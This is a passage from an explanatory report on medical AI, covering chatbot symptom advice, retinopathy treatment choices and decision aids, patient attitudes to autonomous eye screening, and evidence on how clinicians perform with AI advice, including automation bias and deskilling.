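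The advice could also change with small differences in wording. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints GPT-4o's replies to two participants who described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. GPT-4o told one that they might have a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark room. The other had written that the headache came on suddenly and was their worst ever, with a stiff neck, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room. A doctor who hears about a severe headache would ask how quickly it started, but GPT-4o advised the first participant without asking.

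The participants were not ill, which limits how far the results apply to patients. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully than a person working from a script, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models are also old now, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. Newer models contain more medical knowledge, but the tested ones already had enough to do well alone. A model would help people more if it prompted them for missing facts and made its most important advice hard to overlook.

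### When the AI leads the interview

No one seems to have directly repeated the Oxford experiment with 2026 models. The closest newer study is Breda, Yousif and colleagues' *SymptomAI* (2026), in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. One, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the questions that medical students learn, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions and had to ask several rounds of them before giving a final answer.

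All four versions that led the interview were more accurate than the one that let the user lead it, by about 28% on average. An answer counted as accurate if the AI's first five suggestions included the person's diagnosis. The standard questions produced an accurate list for 77.5% of people and the AI's own questions for 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A service that needs to know only a few things, such as an eye screening programme, might therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed set of questions.

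Clinicians who read 517 of the conversations produced less accurate lists than the AI. This comparison favours the AI, because the clinicians could not ask questions or see the patient. Accuracy was also measured against the diagnosis each participant reported having received, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one.

SymptomAI offers a remedy for the first loss in the Oxford study, in which people left out facts the model needed, but no evidence about the second. Breda and colleagues measured whether the AI's list contained the diagnosis, but not whether users understood the list or acted sensibly on it. They also had no group without AI. Repeating the Oxford experiment with an AI-led interview would test for both losses.

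### Written cases and conversations

Most tests of medical LLMs supply all the facts at the start. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to find the facts themselves. It presented each of 1,000 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in two ways. In the written version, the model received the patient's whole account and every test result. In the conversational version, the model received one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, and then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations or tests.

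Another LLM played the patient, working from a script and answering only what the model asked. A separate program supplied the results of tests that the real doctors had performed and reported any other test as unavailable. The table shows how often each model's diagnosis was correct or partly correct. In the last column, every model based its diagnosis on GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations with the patient.

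| Model | Full written case | Its own conversation | GLM 5.3 Flash's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

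Every model's accuracy fell by between 25 and 37 percentage points when it had to gather the facts itself instead of reading a written case. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing written cases but third best when it had to gather the facts. The three weakest models recovered about two thirds or more of their lost accuracy when they worked from GLM's conversations instead of their own, so poor questioning accounted for most of their loss. Asking more questions was not enough, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all their turns but differed in accuracy by more than 20 points.

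GPT-6 Luna recovered only about a quarter of its loss in the same way, which suggests that even the best of the seven models at interviewing missed much of the useful evidence. Some of that evidence came from tests rather than from the patient. A written case may include a biopsy result that nearly establishes the diagnosis, but in a conversation the model has to request the biopsy itself. The experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy was due to poor questions and how much to requesting the wrong tests.

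Ravenda and colleagues did not test doctors, so the results do not show that the models take a worse history than a doctor. Doctors would also lose accuracy if they had to work out a difficult case from one sentence. The journal chooses unusual cases, so the scores would probably be higher for everyday complaints. The seven models did not include the largest reasoning models.

Another reason for caution is that the patients were simulated. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with LLMs playing the participants, the LLMs named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated users also did well in different scenarios from the real users. A model that questions a scripted patient skilfully may therefore still struggle with a real person who forgets a symptom, misunderstands a question or does not mention that she is pregnant.

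## How is a diagnosis turned into a treatment choice, and can AI help?

A diagnosis often leaves more than one reasonable treatment. For the last stage of retinopathy, laser and repeated eye injections protect sight about equally well in people who keep attending appointments. People who stop attending seem to do worse if they have had only injections, so the choice depends partly on whether a patient can keep coming back. Tools that explain the options help patients make better-informed choices. In two trials, patients who used an AI-based tool to help decide about knee surgery made better decisions and later had healthier knees, but neither trial shows how much the AI contributed.

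### Shared decision-making

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient compare the reasonable options, discuss the consequences that matter to the patient, and agree on a plan. They draw on the clinician's knowledge of what each treatment tends to do and the patient's view of which results would justify the burden of treatment.

Some decisions have one clearly best option. A person with advanced proliferative retinopathy should nearly always have treatment, because a large trial in the 1970s found that laser reduced severe sight loss. The patient can still refuse, but few well-informed people would. Other decisions, usually including the choice between laser and injections, depend on the patient's preferences because each option has advantages and drawbacks. An AI system such as AMIE can propose a sensible treatment plan, but the plan can't reflect which drawbacks the patient would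 rather live with unless somebody asks.

### Laser or injections

Laser treatment makes many small burns in the outer part of the retina. This lowers the retina's need for oxygen, so it releases less of the protein (VEGF) that makes fragile new vessels grow. The burns and much of the benefit are permanent. The injections block VEGF directly without burning the retina, but each dose wears off within weeks or months.

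*Five-Year Outcomes of Panretinal Photocoagulation vs Intravitreous Ranibizumab for Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gross, Glassman and colleagues, 2018) reports Protocol S, a randomised trial that compared laser treatment with injections of the drug ranibizumab in 394 eyes of 305 people at 55 US clinics. Eyes in the ranibizumab group were injected every month at first, then as needed. Eyes in the laser group could also have injections if the macula swelled.

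| Over five years | Injections | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Average vision at the end | 20/25 | 20/25 |
| Median number of visits | 43 | 21 |
| Average number of injections | 19.2 | 5.4 |
| New macular swelling that impaired vision | 22% | 38% |
| Detached retina | 7% | 18% |
| Surgery inside the eye | 15% | 22% |

Vision of 20/25 is close to normal, meaning that a person can read at 20 feet what someone with standard eyesight can read at 25. Injected eyes also kept more of their side vision, although the researchers tested this in only 79 eyes and the gap narrowed after the second year. Questionnaires about everyday sight showed no meaningful difference between the groups.

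About half the eyes in the laser group needed at least one more session, but laser still took half as many visits as the injections. In a separate trial called CLARITY, injections of another drug, aflibercept, gave better vision than laser after one year, according to Ophthalmology Times.

A third of the surviving participants in Protocol S did not complete the five-year visit, even though staff phoned them, sent certified letters and paid a search service to find new addresses. The good results therefore apply mainly to people who kept attending.

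### When patients stop attending

*Outcomes of Eyes Lost to Follow-up with Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* (Obeid, Su and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 59 patients who missed follow-up for more than six months immediately after treatment and then returned. By their final visit, the 30 eyes treated only with injections had lost an average of about five lines on an eye chart, while the 46 eyes treated with laser had lost less than half a line. Scar tissue had pulled the retina loose in ten of the injected eyes and one of the laser-treated eyes.

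Doctors had chosen each patient's treatment, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The study also left out everybody who never came back.

A much larger study, which retina specialists discussed on New Retina Radio, used a US registry of eye patients. Of about 73,000 treated eyes, about 8,600 belonged to people who then went a year without a visit. Average vision in the eyes of those who returned had fallen only from 20/55 to 20/60, and recovered within a year of their return. But very poor vision was again more common after injections alone than after laser alone. About 6,000 of the 8,600 eyes never reappeared in the registry, so their condition is unknown.

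A rough calculation shows how much attendance could matter. *Loss to Follow-Up in Patients With Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* (Huang, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) found that 17% of 2,961 people treated for advanced retinopathy or macular swelling dropped out of care. If a patient has a 17% chance of dropping out, and the losses measured by Obeid and colleagues apply, choosing injections over laser would leave the patient reading about four fewer letters on the eye chart on average, which is less than one line. At a 50% chance, the difference would be about 11 letters. These averages combine many people who lose nothing with a few who lose most of their sight, and the registry results suggest the true averages are smaller.

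Some evidence favours injections over laser. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a large study of health records in which people treated only with laser had more bleeding, detached retinas and eye surgery over five years than people treated only with injections. That study excluded patients who were lost to follow-up, so it is compatible with the other two studies. Injections may well be the better choice for someone who attends appointments reliably.

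Huang and colleagues found that patients who had laser were more likely to drop out of care than those who had injections, perhaps because doctors gave laser to people they expected to stop coming. Nita Valikodath, a retina specialist at the University of Michigan, told New Retina Radio that she uses laser as early as possible because patients may drop out. Many patients have both treatments.

Dropping out was also more common among men, people who lived far from the clinic, and Black and Hispanic patients. Software could use these patterns to predict which patients will drop out, but predictions based on race or address would steer some reliable patients away from injections. A doctor can ask whether the patient has transport, can take time off work, or already spends three days a week on dialysis. The answers may also reveal a problem the clinic can solve.

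### Treating milder disease early

Injections can also slow retinopathy before new vessels appear. If injecting this early saved sight, software that found the disease earlier would be more valuable, because more of the people it flagged could benefit from immediate treatment.

A US trial called Protocol W compared regular aflibercept injections with a sham procedure that used no needle, in people with moderate to severe retinopathy but no new vessels. After four years, 34% of the injected eyes had developed new vessels or macular swelling that reduced vision, compared with 57% of the sham-treated eyes. Yet both groups had lost an average of between two and three letters of vision.

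Doctors checked both groups regularly and gave aflibercept to any eye that developed serious complications. The trial therefore compared early injections with careful monitoring and later treatment if needed, and monitoring protected sight just as well with fewer injections. Most people with disease at this stage benefit from early detection only if they return for checks, so that a specialist can watch the eye and treat it in time. The trial does not show what early injections would do for people who cannot return, although they would struggle to attend for injections too.

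### Decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that explains the options and the evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the research network Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Heart treatments and cancer screening were the most common topics.

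Compared with usual care, people who used an aid:

- scored 11.9 points higher on tests of knowledge, out of 100
- were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks
- were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values
- were less likely to leave the decision to the clinician

The reviewers were less certain of the third result than of the others. Decision aids did not change how much people regretted their choice. Using one during a consultation added about a minute and a half.

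Better decisions do not necessarily lead to better health. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024) reports that none of the trials measured whether patients got the health outcomes they had said they preferred. It also reports too little evidence on whether people kept to the treatment they chose, which matters a great deal for eye injections.

### An AI-based aid for knee surgery

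AI could add a personal forecast to a decision aid. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) tested such an aid for people with advanced arthritis who were considering a knee replacement. The software was trained on the records of more than 700,000 people who had the operation. It used details such as a patient's age, weight, other illnesses and current knee function to estimate the chances of improvement and of complications.

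The trial randomly assigned 201 patients at a Texas clinic to two groups. Both received educational material, and one also received the AI forecast and questions about their preferences.

| | Full AI aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (out of 100) | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Regret after 6–9 months (out of 100) | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Treatment matched the patient's choice | 91% | 76% |
| Knee health after 3 months (out of 100) | 51.4 | 48.3 |
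| Knee health after 6–9 months (out of 100) | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 24.8% | 15.0% |

The decision quality score came from patients' answers to questions about the consultation, such as whether the surgeon had discussed the pros and cons and asked what they wanted. The differences in knee health at three months and in the number of operations could be due to chance.

The later difference in knee health is surprisingly large, and extra operations cannot explain it. Only about ten more people in every 100 had surgery with the AI aid, so each would have had to improve by more than 200 points on a 100-point scale to raise the group's average by 22 points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who felt more involved followed their treatment more closely. But patients knew which group they were in and rated their own knees, which could have exaggerated the effect.

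An earlier trial of the same aid, with 129 patients, found a much smaller benefit. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aid raised decision quality by 20 points but knee health by only about five. The 2025 paper also cites another team's trial, in which personalised forecasts did not clearly reduce regret or improve satisfaction or quality of life.

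The comparison groups in both trials of the Texas aid received neither the AI forecast nor the questions about preferences, so the trials cannot separate the effects of the two. The questions may account for much of the improvement in decision quality, since ordinary decision aids include them too. A third group given the questions but no forecast would show what the AI adds.

The forecasts were also only moderately accurate. When one patient benefited from surgery and another did not, the software had assigned the first a higher chance of benefit 77% of the time. It predicted only the results of surgery, so patients had no similarly personalized estimates for exercise or other treatments.

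### Values built into a recommendation

A system that recommends a treatment has to rank the possible outcomes, and its designers may decide the ranking before any patient uses the system. The evidence on laser and injections can support several recommendations.

| What the system puts first | Treatment it would recommend |
|---|---|
| Central vision in people who keep attending | Either |
| Side vision and avoiding macular swelling | Injections |
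| Fewest visits | Laser |
| Protection if the patient stops attending | Laser |

None of these rankings is factually wrong, but a patient who sees only the word "laser" cannot tell that the system gave more weight to reducing clinic visits than to preserving the side vision she needs for driving.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warns that hidden rankings of this kind could bring back paternalistic medicine, with a computer in the doctor's old role. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without regard to quality of life. Some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid months of sickness.

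A doctor and patient can reject an AI system's recommendation, so the decision remains theirs. But this is weak protection if they do not know what the system was designed to achieve, and even knowing may not be enough. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* imagines a patient who wants chemotherapy only if it will let her live to see her granddaughter's birth. Software designed to maximise length of life might seem to suit her, but unless the software gives its reasons, neither she nor her doctor can tell whether its advice fits that hope.

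McDougall proposes designing systems that respond to each patient's goals. An eye clinic's software could ask patients about driving, travel and fear of needles, then show how each treatment would affect what they care about. The knee aid partly did this by printing patients' preferences beside the forecast and leaving the surgeon and patient to weigh them.

Software that asks patients questions on a screen can still record a misunderstanding as a preference. The woman in the earlier example, who may blame laser treatment for her father's blindness, might say she wants to avoid laser no matter what. A doctor should talk to her about this before the software ranks her options.

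### What patients expect the doctor to do

Patients may also misunderstand who made their diagnosis. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Rustam, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins eye clinics in Maryland after staff photographed their eyes with a handheld camera that used the AEYE-DS software. The system is meant to work without a doctor reading the image.

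Ninety-two per cent of participants were satisfied with the screening, and 76% were comfortable with AI as part of an eye exam. But 83% would trust the AI more if a doctor supervised it, and only 31% agreed that it could replace a doctor's visit. Almost all (94%) believed that doctors would always be responsible for the diagnosis, even if AI evaluated the scans.

That belief is roughly right for people the software flags, because a specialist should examine them before any treatment, but it is wrong for people the software clears, because a doctor might never look at their photographs. Legal responsibility can also shift. Hanhart and colleagues report that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnostic errors, although most AI companies do not.

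Some participants may have meant that doctors *should* remain responsible, which is an opinion about policy, not a mistake. The participants were also already patients at a specialist eye clinic, and people who have no eye doctor might be more willing to accept software in place of a visit. Trust also varied between groups. Of the 24 Hispanic participants, 75% trusted an AI result as much as a health professional's, compared with 25% of the 20 Black participants, though these groups are too small to give reliable percentages.

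About 64% of participants preferred screening led by people even if the results took longer. A clinic that uses autonomous software should therefore tell patients beforehand that a doctor will see their photographs only if the software flags them or cannot read them. It should also explain how to arrange an ordinary eye exam instead.

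## Do clinicians decide better when they see the AI's answer?

An accurate AI system does not reliably make a skilled doctor more accurate. In a large experiment, an AI system outperformed 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Doctors have to recognise which advice to follow, and they often reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Some trials found better results when researchers changed how the doctor and the AI worked together.

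### Knowing when to defer

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. Working alone, the doctor is right for 80 patients and the AI for 85, but some of their mistakes are on different patients. The table shows what might happen when the doctor sees the AI's answers before deciding.

| Without advice | Patients | What the doctor does with the advice | Correct final decisions |
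|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 70 | Keeps the shared answer | 70 |
| Only the AI is right | 15 | Accepts the advice for 6 and overrides it for 9 | 6 |
| Only the doctor is right | 10 | Accepts the advice for 6 and overrides it for 4 | 4 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

With the AI's advice, the doctor corrects six mistakes but makes six new ones, so the doctor is still right about 80 patients, five fewer than the AI alone.

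A doctor who always knew whom to believe would get 95 cases right. A doctor who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would average 82.5, halfway between the doctor's own score of 80 and the AI's 85. To beat the AI, the doctor has to tell good advice from bad fairly well. For example, accepting 12 of the 15 correct suggestions and only 3 of the 10 wrong ones would give 89 correct decisions.

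### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists have used this kind of software since 1998, when the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms. CAD marks suspicious spots on the X-ray, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs further tests.

Much of the early support for CAD came from reader studies, in which radiologists typically read the same selected, stored mammograms with and without the software. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* describes one from 2003, in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. All the mammograms had originally passed as clear, but 31 of the women developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

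About a quarter of the women in that study had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, calculated that in ordinary screening, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. It would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, which the radiologist would have to dismiss while acting on the mark that revealed the extra cancer.

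Insurance payments helped computer-aided detection (CAD) spread. In 2001, US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

Early results from ordinary practice were disappointing. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography centres in three US states started using CAD. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, hardly more than the 4.15 found before. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could be due to chance.

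Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same (91.6% and 91.4%). Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software does not explain the result.

Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), with 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without CAD. Part of that increase may be overdiagnosis.

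The most worrying result is that 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). They may have looked less carefully at areas the software had not marked. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible abnormality suspicious if CAD had missed it. But they advise caution about the comparison of the 107 radiologists, because it was a subgroup analysis and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with CAD.

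CAD from that period was much less accurate than current AI, so we cannot use these studies to predict how radiologists perform with newer systems. Researchers need to run experiments in which radiologists use those systems.

### Radiologists and AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read stored chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI prediction and some with both. The prediction was a probability that a given abnormality was present. Before starting, they learned how accurate the AI was and saw its predictions for 50 example patients.

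For each patient, they estimated the probability of each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference standard.

The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI prediction produced no clear improvement, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

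A statistically ideal combination of the software's predictions and the radiologists' own judgements would have had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the software alone. Radiologists did better with AI when its prediction showed high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but worse when the prediction was near the middle of the scale. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

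Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

The second mistake makes a radiologist more confident without adding any new information. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 40%. The software reads the same shadow and also gives 40%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the combined probability would be 80%, but if both estimates rest entirely on the same shadow, it is still 40%.

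In practice, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so their estimates did not move as far as 80%. But after seeing uncertain predictions, they raised their estimates in cases where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

#### Which radiologists benefit

In the experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no reliable way to identify them in advance. They analysed 140 radiologists from the same project across 15 findings, so their results do not independently confirm the main result.

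Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' error on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.3. For the question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the range was wider, from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 8.9. Years of experience, training in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

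The weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more either. They seem to gain more when researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, because someone who did badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. The AI's accuracy did matter, since radiologists did worse when its predictions were further from the truth.

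These radiologists were reading old X-rays, and their decisions affected no patients. The software also dates from 2019. Radiologists who use a system every day might learn when to trust it.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that most of the flags were right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Radiologists still differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them.

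### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a woman did not have cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they probably made some of the errors before properly examining the abnormality.

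Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better overall without them.

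The harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers. At the rates in the eye-tracking experiment, radiologists would find about four of those ten with the AI, compared with seven without it. The AI would still increase the total found if it helped radiologists find more than three extra cancers among the other 90.

Dratsch proposed several remedies to RSNA, the radiology society that published his study, including showing users the probability behind each suggestion, teaching them how the system reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities may not be enough alone, because the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw them and still misused them.

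### Doctors and language models

An LLM gives a doctor possible diagnoses and reasons for them, which should make its advice easier to judge than a bare probability. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by randomly assigning 50 US doctors to work through written cases with ordinary references only or with GPT-4 as well. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were almost the same, at 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

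The doctors therefore had access to a better answer than their own but made little use of it. This may be partly because the researchers prompted GPT-4 carefully in the solo test, while the doctors had no training in prompting it.

#### Training and the order of work

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran two trials in Pakistan with doctors who had 20 hours of training in using AI. In the first, doctors with GPT-4o scored about 71% on written cases, while those with only ordinary references scored about 43%. Goh and colleagues found a far smaller gain. The training may have helped, but the model, the doctors and the cases also differed, and the trial did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones.

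The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained to check an LLM's answers would notice mistakes in them. The researchers put deliberate errors into the LLM's advice for three of six cases. Doctors who received this advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

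In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately. The AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinician gives an opinion first, then sees the AI's | 82% |
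| Clinician sees the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Clinicians did better with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they or the AI gave an opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, so comparing opinions may matter more than who goes first. But the clinicians did not score higher than the AI alone. The written cases contained all the facts, so clinicians had no extra information to add.

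#### Certified software that saved time

In the 2026 ALLIANCE trial, the software was often wrong. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based system certified for medical use in Europe. According to a listing on Syfrah, doctors in the comparison group could use any resource except LLMs.

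| | With Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the time saving was clear. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 22.2% of first diagnoses in the AI group and 23.3% in the comparison group were correct before either group used any resource. Looking things up therefore helped both groups by about the same amount.

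Prof. Valmed alone also got 33.3% of first diagnoses right, so these doctors were not ignoring a much more accurate system, as the doctors in the GPT-4 trial had. Some relied on it too much. The AI group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while its accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%.

Saving nearly two minutes per case is useful if accuracy does not suffer. But the trial provides little evidence about specialists or common complaints, because only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists and it used only three cases, all rare diseases.

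### Reviews of randomised trials

Combining trials has not produced a clear answer. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) combined five randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.18 standard deviations. An improvement of that size would put the average clinician using AI ahead of about 57% of clinicians without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.362, and the result loses statistical significance if one of the trials is left out.

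The review's figures are also hard to reconcile. Four of the trials tested deep learning, with a reported average effect of 0.38. The fifth included only 58 doctors and had an effect of 0.02. Adding such a small trial should lower the average to around 0.3, but the review's combined estimate is 0.18. That estimate is therefore a weak basis for any decision about deployment.

Five trials are also only a small part of the evidence. Diagnostic Imaging describes another review that found 49 randomised trials of AI in cancer imaging alone, none of which measured patient outcomes. Outside imaging, *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* (van de Sande, Chung and colleagues, 2024) examined 64 randomised trials of AI that supports clinical decisions. In 31 of them (48%), AI did not significantly improve the main outcome. Many of these trials concerned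 treatment or self-care, so 48% is not a failure rate for diagnostic AI.

### Loss of skill

Trials usually compare clinicians with and without AI over a short period. They can miss a slower effect, in which clinicians who use AI routinely become worse at working without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still performed some examinations without it.

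The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI help in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a lack of basic training.

The drop may have other causes. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients examined later may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also performed more colonoscopies after AI arrived, 1,382 in total compared with 795 before, and hurried or tired doctors could miss more adenomas. Even when they used AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Loss of skill would not readily explain that, which suggests that the patients or the working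 conditions had changed.

The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill but weak evidence of how large the loss is. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months and then test them all without it. In eye screening, the equivalent test would have graders assess photographs without seeing the software's result.

### Better ways to divide the work

Showing clinicians what the AI based its answer on can help them. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's score and 83.8% for those who also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

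Another approach is to have the clinician and the AI read different cases. Agarwal and colleagues used the results of their experiment to calculate who should read each X-ray for signs of airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung. The best policy usually assigned an X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The AI would read the cases in which it was confident, and radiologists would read many of the uncertain ones.

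Even when the calculation treated a missed case as extremely harmful, radiologists read only about half the X-rays under this policy. It led to fewer harmful errors than having a radiologist read every X-ray, and saved about half the cost of the radiologists' time.

Nobody tested the policy on new patients, and it handles each abnormality separately, although a chest X-ray can show several. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. If they learned to combine the AI's predictions correctly with their own judgement, the best policy would have them read many more cases with the AI's help.

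Some screening programmes already divide cases in a similar way. In the Swedish MASAI trial of mammography, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each image. In the UK proposal for eye screening, human graders would see only the photographs that the software had flagged.

Graders who know that the software has flagged every photograph they see may lean towards finding disease. A programme could reduce this bias by mixing in some photographs the software had cleared, without saying which they were. This would also uncover some of the disease the software missed and give graders practice at recognising healthy eyes.

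## Has AI reading of scans improved patients' outcomes?

Researchers have tested AI in working breast, lung and bowel cancer services, but none of these trials has shown that it reduces deaths. In Swedish breast screening, AI cut radiologists' reading by 44% and helped them find more cancers, with no sign that more women developed cancer between screening rounds. In English hospitals, it sped up reports on chest X-rays, but patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed noticeably sooner. In colonoscopy, it helps doctors find more small growths, but nobody knows yet whether this prevents cancer.

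### Choosing which mammograms need two readers

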